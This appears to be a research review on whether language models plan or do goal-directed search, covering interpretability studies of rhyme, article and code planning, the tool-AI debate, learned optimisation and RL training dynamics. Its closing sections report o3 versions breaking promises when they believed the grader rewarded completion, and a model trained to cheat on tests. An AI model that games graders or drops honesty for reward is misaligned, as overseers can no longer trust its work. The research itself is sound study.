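Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot prompt to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller open model, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". They looked for a feature that favoured a later word and that, when suppressed, changed the next token and the words in between and removed the later word from the line. They found none. The features that favoured "habit" affected the output only at the last word, so this model seems to have improvised.

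Hanna and Ameisen found something in between when they tested whether Qwen-3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters could write a rhyming second line for each of 985 first lines. The largest model succeeded about 60% of the time. Near the end of the second line, features that respond to the approaching line break make the model attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve its rhyme. When the researchers strengthened these features early in the line, the larger models produced a rhyming word more than two tokens too soon.

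They then replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those for a different sound. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, and the words in between changed as well. To see whether those words prepared for the new rhyme, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word of each line and had the model supply it again, while still steering it towards the new rhyme. It produced the new rhyme about equally often whether the rest of the line came from the steered or the original version. They concluded that these models do little to prepare for a rhyme in the words leading up to it.

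In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion after studying 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations at the end of lines that rhyme with "sick", then did the same for lines that rhyme with "pain". They added the difference between the two averages to the activations at a single token at the end of a new first line. This changed the rhyme in every model, usually about as reliably as the model rhymed without the intervention.

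To test the words leading up to the rhyme, Maar and colleagues took second lines that a model had written, removed the first line and the last word, and asked the model to finish what remained. Every model restored the original rhyme more often than chance. Gemma 2 9B, steered from "wing" towards words like "light", wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" instead of "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Most readers would also expect "light" after "bathed in a golden". They call implicit planning a universal mechanism.

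The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the steering itself pushes the model towards the new rhyme, which could hide a modest effect of the preceding words. Maar and colleagues' test is more sensitive, but a line can pass it even if only its last two or three words lead to the rhyme. In Gemma 2 9B, they found that the two attention heads that carried the rhyme mattered mostly towards the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen also found features in the larger Qwen models that seem to prepare short phrases such as "in the night". Both studies are compatible with models that attend to the earlier rhyme as they near the end of a line and choose the last few words to fit it.

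### Where the rhyme is stored

Steering at the last word of the first line has another weakness. Changing the vector for "brick" in an early layer so that it resembles "pain" is much like changing the word in the prompt, and any model that can rhyme should respond to that. A test at the newline is more informative because the newline has no rhyme of its own, so any rhyme information there must have been put there by the model.

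Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared the two positions in 14 open models from three families. Probes could read the coming rhyme word from the newline in many models, and the signal grew with size. On general text, by contrast, probes for the token eight places ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. They then patched activations from a first line with a different ending, such as "fear" instead of "fright", and counted how often the second line rhymed with the new word. The table gives the results of patching every layer at one position:

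| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the newline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the information at the newline. Probes also found information there in the other models, but it made almost no difference to the poem. In Gemma-3-27B, patching five attention heads that carry information from the last word to the newline had about 90% of the effect of patching the newline's whole vector at the best single layer. Ma and Rui used only five pairs of first lines, but Maar and colleagues also found that the newline matters in Gemma-3-27B and in Gemma 2 9B.

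Claude's planned words were also at the newline, so Gemma-3-27B may use a similar method. However, Ma and Rui measured whether the rhyme changed, and it would also change if the newline held only a sound and the model chose the word later.

Work on response planning shows the same gap between the information a probe can read and the information a model uses. In 2025 Zhichen Dong and colleagues trained probes to predict features of a model's whole response from its activations on the prompt, and took the probes' success as a sign of planning. Hanna and Ameisen tested one such case, in which a model continues a story by introducing an animal. From the activations at the last token of the prompt, a probe could predict fairly well which of four common animals Llama-3-8B would choose.

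Hanna and Ameisen then replaced all the activations at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested, the second prompt's animal appeared less than 10% of the time, and usually the animal didn't change. Other tokens in the prompt may carry the same information, so this doesn't rule out an early choice of animal. But most of the continuations were generic phrases like "a small, curious", which fit many animals besides a fox, so the model could produce them without choosing an animal in advance.

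### "An accountant" and other short plans

The clearest evidence in open models comes from plans that reach only one or two words ahead. A model should continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an" only because the word after that will be "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models 458 such descriptions. All the models were good at choosing "a", the more common article. The two smallest never chose "an", while the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right.

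Features for "accountant" were active before the article. Switching off such features made "an" less likely. On questions the models had got wrong, multiplying the features by five made "an" much more likely. Neither change had much effect when the right article was "a", perhaps because "a" is the default and needs no preparation.

The "accountant" feature raises the logit of "an" mostly through other features, including ones for choosing an article. Hanna and Ameisen tested the simpler explanation, that the effect is direct, by holding all the other features fixed, and the effect became much weaker. This is another example of composition, which doesn't require search.

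The smaller models failed on sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". They could work out that one dog was left, but wrote "there are 1 dog", so being able to produce the right number was not enough for them to choose the matching verb before it.

Code allows slightly longer plans. Nainani and colleagues studied 60 short programming tasks that the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B had solved. By their criteria, the model planned on 13 and improvised on 11, and they could not classify the rest. One task was to sort a list of pairs by the second item, which in Python has index 1. Features for the digit "1" were active eight tokens before the model wrote it, when it was about to write a comma. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model closed the bracket instead and never specified what to sort by.

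### Does next-token training produce it?

Hanna and Ameisen suggest why training on text might encourage little planning. If a model fails to predict "an", the training text supplies the "an" anyway, and the model can then predict "accountant" without having prepared for it. A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own output has to continue from the words it has already generated.

Base models still plan to some extent. Maar and colleagues tested the base version of every model but one. These rhymed less consistently than the instruction-tuned versions, but all passed the test of restoring the rhyme. Steering the answer to a question towards a noun that needs "a" instead of "an" also shifted the article in all 23 models. The newline also held a usable rhyme in the base versions of Gemma 2 9B and Gemma-3-27B, so further training did not create that mechanism.

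The base version of Gemma-2-2B solved all 11 programming tasks on which the tuned version had improvised, but only 7 of the 13 on which the tuned version had planned. Those 13 may just be harder. One of the base model's failures on them is the closest example in these studies to a model weighing two options. The task was to compute the $n$th tetrahedral number, $n(n+1)(n+2)/6$. Some of the base model's features favoured a later "2", which the right formula needs, and others favoured a minus sign, which led to a wrong formula. The model wrote the wrong formula, but it wrote the right one when Nainani and colleagues suppressed the minus-sign features.

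### Networks that learn to search a graph

Finding a route through a graph, a set of points with links between them, is a standard search problem. Saparov and colleagues trained transformers on this problem in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024). They found that transformers can learn to search if the training examples are suitable, and they traced how a trained network searches.

For each point in the graph, the network stores the set of points reachable from it, and it merges these sets from layer to layer. On the chain A→B→C→D→E, A's set first contains only B, and C's contains only D. After one merge, A's set contains B and C, and C's contains D and E. After another, A's set contains B, C, D and E. The distance covered can double with each layer, as it did when merging swaps in the game with five cups.

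If a network stores the set of places reachable from each possible next step, it can choose the step whose set contains the destination. It would then be comparing steps by their outcomes within one forward pass, although it works out all the reachable places at once rather than trying one route after another. So the transformer design doesn't rule out this kind of comparison on small problems.

The method was hard to learn on larger graphs. Making the models larger didn't help, and they still struggled when they could write intermediate steps. The shape of the graph also matters. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) reports that transformers learned which points are connected in simple grids but did poorly on graphs made of many separate chains.

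Ye, Fu and colleagues explain how training examples can determine whether a transformer learns an algorithm or a heuristic in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025). They proved that a simplified transformer with $L$ layers can determine which points in a graph are connected if no two connected points are more than $3^L$ steps apart, which is 27 steps for three layers. When most training graphs are within this limit, the network learns the exact algorithm. Graphs beyond the limit push it towards a heuristic based on how many links each point has. When the researchers left those graphs out of the training data, standard transformers learned the exact algorithm too.

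### Comparing alternatives in a text model

None of these studies shows a language model comparing alternatives by their outcomes within a forward pass. Claude had features for "rabbit" and "habit", and Gemma-2-2B had features for two formulas, but both models may just have followed whichever option had more support. To show such a comparison, an experimenter would have to find an internal estimate of how well each continuation would turn out, then change one estimate and see the model's choice change.

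Failing to find such a comparison is weak evidence that it never happens. Most of these methods look for features tied to a single later word or rhyme, and an evaluation of a whole line or program might not have such a feature. The models studied are also far less capable than the best models of late 2026, and several kinds of planning became stronger as models got larger.

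## Does the evidence show that superhuman prediction needs no goal-directed search?

There is no clear sign of such comparisons in language models, but this does not establish that a system could predict better than any human by composing patterns, without ever searching for ways to reach a goal. If a system could do this, developers could build very capable predictors without building systems that pursue goals.

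### From tool AI to predictors

The idea is older than today's language models. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, which worked on the risks of advanced AI, for neglecting what he called tool AI. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces that part of the critique. His example was Google Maps, which scores several routes by factors such as distance and traffic and displays the best one. A tool calculates which action would score highest and explains the result to its user, while an agent makes the same calculation but carries out the action. Karnofsky argued that programmers can usually choose between the two, and that a tool has no reason to trick anyone.

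The tool Karnofsky proposed does search. He suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence inherently involves considering possible actions and scoring each one. His proposal was about what happens after the search, so it did not depend on the view that good answers need no search.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, answered in the 2012 post *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* that a planning tool and an agent would be much more alike inside than outside, because both need a model of the world and a way to find good plans among too many to check. Even Google Maps can't try every route. Yudkowsky would have built it on A* search, which repeatedly extends the route with the lowest sum of distance so far and estimated distance remaining.

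Yudkowsky's other example was the Rubik's Cube. It took about 30 years of research to produce a program that solves any position in at most 20 moves. Nobody can do this with innate planning ability alone. People managed it by studying the puzzle's structure and inventing a better search algorithm, so a system that outdoes humanity on such problems may have to invent algorithms too.

He also asked how a tool would choose its explanations. If it picks the one with the best predicted effect on the user, it is acting on the world through the user, and it may pick a false explanation that leads the user to do something useful.

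GPT-3 changed the debate because it was a capable system trained only to predict text. In 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus described such models as simulators, meaning that the goals belong to the characters they write and not to the network. In this view, a simulator can write a scheming character's words, but it will just as readily write the scene in which the scheme fails. Its training also gives it no incentive to control its prompts, because it never influences them.

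These arguments involve three properties that can occur separately:

| System | Compares options by outcome | Steers towards an outcome | Acts without a person in between |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google Maps | Yes | Only the trip that the user requests | No |
| Thermostat | No | Yes, the set temperature | Yes |
| Taxi network trained on random walks | No sign of it | Yes, the destination in its prompt | No, it only writes moves |
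| Chess engine playing online | Yes | Yes, winning | Yes, within the game |

The claim about prediction applies only to the column on comparing options. A system that never compares options could still steer towards an outcome, and its developers could give it access to a bank account.

### The argument in steps

Nobody seems to have set out the case for the claim in full, but it would go roughly like this:

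1. Language models solve reasoning tasks with bags of heuristics.
2. A bag of heuristics does not carry out goal-directed search.
3. Language models already predict better than humans.
4. Predicting still better takes only more heuristics of the same kind.
5. Therefore, superhuman prediction needs no goal-directed search.

In one sense, superhuman prediction trivially needs no goal-directed search, because a large enough table could hold the best prediction for every possible input, and looking up an entry isn't search. But no one could build such a table. There are more than $10^{190}$ pairs of 100-digit prime numbers, far too many to list their products. The useful question is whether networks that people can build and that training can find need search to predict that well.

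A single model with all the properties in the first three steps would be enough to prove that prediction at its level doesn't need goal-directed search. So far, the evidence comes from different models. For instance, Nikankin and colleagues found heuristics in Llama3-8B's arithmetic, while the direct comparison with human predictors used older models. Extending the conclusion to much stronger systems also requires the fourth step, which has the least support.

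### How typical are the known heuristics?

The best evidence for bags of heuristics comes from easy tasks or weak models. Nikankin and colleagues used numbers up to 300 and followed the training of a model that got only 4% of its subtractions right. When Feucht and colleagues examined small sums in Llama-3.1-8B, which is good at them, they found a reusable intermediate result and something close to an algorithm. Networks may rely on bags of heuristics until they learn a task properly. The small network that Wang and colleagues trained on two-step questions went through such a change, replacing memorised answers with a general circuit long after it had learned its training examples.

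A defender could correctly reply that models that add well still seem to multiply using partial rules, so the rules aren't just a feature of weak models. But those models are also bad at multiplication.

The published findings may also overrepresent simple rules, as Sodium warned. Suppose a network contains 50 simple mechanisms and 50 complicated ones, and that available methods find half of the simple ones but only a tenth of the complicated ones. Researchers would publish 25 simple mechanisms and 5 complicated ones, and a reader might conclude that five-sixths of the network's mechanisms are simple. The real proportions are unknown. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) announced that Anthropic's interpretability team was shifting away from trying to fully explain neural networks, and acknowledged that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven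 difficult. The unexplained remainder could consist of more heuristics or include search.

*David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026) summarises an essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who audited neurons in Qwen3-32B. About 90% seemed to have one main job, and only 2 to 4% looked like arbitrary mixtures. If this holds up, neurons that each do several unrelated things hide fewer mechanisms than researchers feared. But we can infer little from this about whether the model searches, because a neuron with one clear job can still be part of a search.

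Search would also be harder to find in a language model than in a chess network. Jenner and colleagues could test Leela for look-ahead because each future move has its own square, but the outcome of a paragraph or a proof has no such fixed location.

### Search made of heuristics

Even a complete list of the simple rules a network uses would not rule out search. A network that stores the set of places reachable from each place, like those that Saparov and colleagues trained on graphs, could choose its next step with rules such as "if B's set contains the destination, raise the score of moving to B". Each rule is easy to read and concerns only one possible step, but together the rules compare the available steps by where they lead.

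Search programs depend on heuristics too. A* needs an estimate of the remaining distance, and a chess engine needs a quick way to judge the positions it reaches. With a better estimate, the program has fewer options to check, and with a perfect one it could choose the next step by comparing only the immediate options. Learned rules and search are often used together, so finding one is not evidence against the other.

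A defender of the argument can use a stricter meaning of "bag", in which no rule uses another rule's result. Such a bag can't search, because it can't follow the consequences of a plan from one step to the next. But researchers have found composition in Llama, Claude and Qwen, which makes it much harder to maintain that language models solve reasoning tasks with bags of this kind. Models may well be bags of heuristics in the looser sense, but those bags can search. The argument only seems to work if the meaning of "bag" changes between the claim that models are bags and the claim that bags can't search.

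The answer also depends on whether the claim is about one forward pass or a whole response. Malach's linear predictor is a bag of heuristics even in the strict sense, but when it writes out intermediate steps it can carry out any algorithm, including a search. Kniazev and Fijalkow's Sudoku model searches in the text it writes, whether or not it also searches within a forward pass.

### Better than which humans, and at what?

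A model might be better than people at predicting the next token of ordinary text, better than people at a particular task, or better than any author whose writing it learned from. Evidence for one of these is often poor evidence for the others.

In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) asked 60 people to name the most likely next token in random passages of web text, and showed them the correct one after each guess. Over 18,530 guesses, participants were right 29% of the time on average, compared with 56% for GPT-3. Even GPT-Neo, with only 125 million parameters, beat every participant. Practice made little difference, since the seven people who made more than 500 guesses each still scored between 26% and 32%.

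Part of the gap may come from the odd way models split text. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, people came considerably closer to the models. But this filter also removed many rare names, which models may be better at predicting because they have read so much.

Naming the likeliest token is not quite what models are trained to do. They give a probability to every token, and nobody can do that by hand for a vocabulary of 50,000. Shlegeris and colleagues therefore showed 54 people a passage with two candidate tokens, the real one and one generated by GPT-2, and asked for the odds between them. If $h(x\mid c)$ is the probability that a person gives to token $x$ after the context $c$, the probability of the correct token $y$ follows from such odds:

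$$h(y\mid c)=\left(\sum_x\frac{h(x\mid c)}{h(y\mid c)}\right)^{-1}$$

Suppose only four tokens were possible, and a participant thought one wrong token was twice as likely as the right one and the other two were each half as likely. These ratios, plus 1 for the right token, add up to 4, so the participant gave the right token a probability of 25%. The researchers estimated the full sum from a sample of plausible alternatives. People did worse than small GPT-2 models on this measure too, but this result is less reliable because participants could choose from only 11 levels of confidence, some found the scoring hard to understand, and the method heavily penalises overconfidence.

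Superhuman next-token prediction almost certainly needs no goal-directed search. It is hard to believe that GPT-Neo-125M beats people by comparing plans. But an advantage in predicting tokens has little to do with planning. Shlegeris and colleagues point out that people write more coherent text than GPT-2 does. Writing requires only one reasonable continuation, while prediction requires weighing all the plausible ones. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that models may predict better than people because they store more general knowledge, and that a model can do so and still plan poorly.

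An average over all tokens also hides failures on the few that might require search. The figures for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, correspond to a loss of about 3.6 bits per token on text held back from training. If one token in 10,000 is the answer to a hard problem, and the model gives that answer a probability of one in a thousand, the loss on that token is about 10 bits, but this adds only 0.001 bits to the average. A model could therefore fail all such problems and still have a far lower average loss than any human.

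Ruoss and colleagues' chess network beats nearly all people with almost no search during play. But it learned from an engine that did search, so this result doesn't show that a network could become as strong without search at any stage.

The 2026 proofs go beyond what any mathematician had achieved, so they are better examples of a model surpassing the people who wrote its training text. But they are weak evidence that a model can do this without search, because Claude worked on the Riemann hypothesis with a mathematician and a proof checker, and could try ideas and discard those that failed.

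### A target harder than writing

Yudkowsky argued in the 2023 post *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that learning to predict human text does not have to stop at human ability. The internet probably contains a list of numbers with their prime factors. Whoever wrote it only had to multiply, for example 89 × 97 = 8,633. If the list puts the product first, a model that has just read 8,633 has to factor it to predict what comes next, which is much harder than multiplying. The same goes for cryptographic hashes, which are easy to compute from a text but very hard to reverse.

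Much other writing is also harder to predict than to produce. A news story reports what happened that day, and a scientific paper reports the result of an experiment, when perhaps nobody could have predicted either. An author may spend hours on a passage that the model has to predict in a single forward pass per token. Predicting which mistake someone will make also takes more insight than making it. Yudkowsky imagines a person who makes up a string of nonsense words, and a mind that gives a 20% probability to the next one being "mongo". The mind has to work out a great deal about the speaker, who can say anything.

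Yudkowsky concludes that GPT models are being trained on a task harder than being a human. He also thinks it would be surprising if they solved it by thinking the way humans do.

A commenter objected that the title makes a claim about what the models are, while the argument is about what their training rewards. A demanding training target doesn't determine how a model meets it, or whether it does. For example, GPT-4 was trained to predict prime factors, but Yudkowsky himself expects it to fail for large primes. Other readers defended a narrower interpretation, that next-token training keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human level. That seems right, though the reward for predicting rare, difficult tokens correctly may be tiny.

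If the training task doesn't show that a model thinks in some powerful, inhuman way, it doesn't show that the model is a harmless pattern matcher either. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that people who stress next-token prediction are confusing levels of description. At the level where an AI is a next-token predictor, a human is a predictor of sense data, yet humans can still plan.

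Yudkowsky's examples suggest that some predictions require search or something equally laborious. Factoring a large number, for instance, takes far more than recognising it. But this search needn't be goal-directed, because the options are candidate factors, not courses of action. Predicting a strong chess player's next move is closer to the worrying kind of search, because the predictor may have to compare moves by how well they lead to a win, even though winning is the player's goal and not its own. A system could therefore do goal-directed search to predict a person, as janus's account would allow, without being disposed to pursue that person's goal in other contexts.

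### Would more of the same be enough?

People often cite models' failures at combining steps as evidence that models rely on heuristics. If that explanation is right, the failures are also evidence against the view that there is no limit to how well heuristics can predict. GPT-4 correctly answered about 10% of Greenblatt's two-hop questions when it couldn't write out its reasoning. If it failed because it had only heuristics, then heuristics were not enough for those questions, and a predictor that uses only heuristics should stay weak wherever the next token depends on several steps.

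One can reply that the failures are shrinking, since GPT-6 Astra got every chained lookup right in one set of tests. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how it did this, so we can't credit its success to a larger bag of heuristics. It did much worse on Sudoku and KenKen. This could be because a forward pass has become better at following chains but still has little room for search, or because the model does search internally but runs out of layers.

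There is also no proof that a given level of prediction requires search. The theorems about transformers show a limit on how many dependent steps fit into one forward pass, but search is only one way to use those steps. Fairly good evidence suggests that models without goal-directed search can beat people at guessing ordinary text, and at some tasks if training supplies the results of earlier searches. The evidence doesn't show that models without such search can predict better than every author on problems that nobody has solved.

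### When training would favour a search procedure

In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues asked what kinds of training would lead a network to search. They call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score highly on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in but isn't an optimiser, because people did all the optimising when they designed it. Likewise, a training process that searches could produce a network that does no searching itself.

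They expected varied tasks to favour optimisers. Suppose training has a total amount of optimisation $P$ to spend on $N$ kinds of task. It can spend $x$ on a general search procedure, which improves performance on every task by $f(x)$, and divide the rest among specialised rules. The average result on each task is then

$$\frac{P-x}{N}+f(x)$$

For example, let $P$ be 100, and suppose a search procedure uses 20 of it and adds 10 to performance on every task. With one kind of task, specialised rules alone give 100, while rules plus search give 80 + 10 = 90. With two kinds, both give 50 on each. With ten kinds, rules alone give 10 on each, while rules plus search give 8 + 10 = 18.

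Heuristics can carry over between tasks, but the formula assumes that only the search procedure does. Llama-3.1-8B uses nearly the same neurons for plain sums and for calculations with months, weekdays and hours, and that mechanism doesn't compare options. If many heuristics are this reusable, training can become much more varied before search is worthwhile.

Hubinger and colleagues give two other reasons to expect optimisers. A short search procedure can produce behaviour that would take many rules to describe, and training often favours simpler solutions. Predicting people may also require a model of how people plan, and the network could reuse that model for its own choices.

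Search takes time, however, so training that favours fast answers should favour heuristics. This pressure is severe within a forward pass and much weaker in a long chain of thought. Learning to search also helps a network less if developers build search into the surrounding program, as they did for AlphaZero. Ordinary training improves a network through small changes, so it may never produce a search procedure that helps only once all its parts are in place.

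### Reinforcement learning rewards results

The argument from prediction applies most naturally to base models. While a base model learns from text, nothing it outputs changes what it reads next. In reinforcement learning, training can reinforce an early token for making a later success possible, and so can favour choices with useful consequences.

This doesn't mean the model must search for those consequences. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) proposes describing models in terms of computations that particular contexts activate and that gain or lose influence through selection. One example is a robot's rule to grab trash whenever a trash detector is active near the centre of its view. Training can strengthen this rule because it earns reward, even though the rule doesn't refer to reward. A model made of such rules would still be a bag of heuristics.

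*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this kind of selection with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution. In its simplest form, the equation gives the change in the average level of a trait $z$ as

$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}$$

where $w$ measures how strongly selection favours each response. If 10% of responses have a trait and each counts 1.2 times as much as the others, the share rises to 0.12/1.02, or about 11.8%. In experiments with small language models, traits that went along with reward became more common even though they did nothing to earn it. But a trait that no response displayed couldn't grow at all. This makes the starting point important. A base model has learned from people who plan, weigh options and guess what an examiner wants, so all of these can appear in its responses before reinforcement learning begins.

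Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether reinforcement learning makes models aim at the judgment of their grader, the automated process that scores their work. This is hard to tell from ordinary behaviour, because a model that aims to please the grader usually acts like one that aims to do what its developers intended. So the researchers gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs by training them on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewards completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other's implied the reverse. Then the researchers gave both copies a coding task that a model could complete only by breaking a promise.

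They applied this method to early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single training run without safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on the grader's supposed preference. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend across 14 coding evaluations of style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. In pairings that didn't involve the grader, the model's preferences changed comparatively little during training. The researchers also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had been trained to cheat on tests. Its average shift towards the grader's supposed preference was 86 percentage points, compared with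 33 for the unmodified model.

These results are evidence of something like a goal, since a single change in belief redirected the model's behaviour in new situations. They are not evidence of search, because a model with the rule "recall what the grader likes, and do that" would give the same results without comparing any outcomes, much as the taxi network follows its compass without comparing routes. The late version of o3 often discussed the conflict in its chain of thought, so it may have weighed some options there. Højmark and colleagues leave open whether such a model pursues approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

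The effect may not be general. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same approach on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers released versions from before and after reinforcement learning. OpenAI has published far less about how it trained o3, so it is hard to say which difference between the two models explains the different results.

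One candidate is the variety of the training tasks. In the mathematical toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate by the end of training if the tasks are diverse enough. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a more general framework for why traits spread. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. This is because working out what the grader rewards can help on any task, while a rule for one type of coding problem gains influence only when that problem comes up.

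This is close to the reason Hubinger and colleagues gave for expecting search, but the strategy that spreads could be a general heuristic instead. Either way, developers now train their leading models extensively with reinforcement learning on many kinds of task, so even a proof that base models predict without goal-directed search would not cover the models people use.
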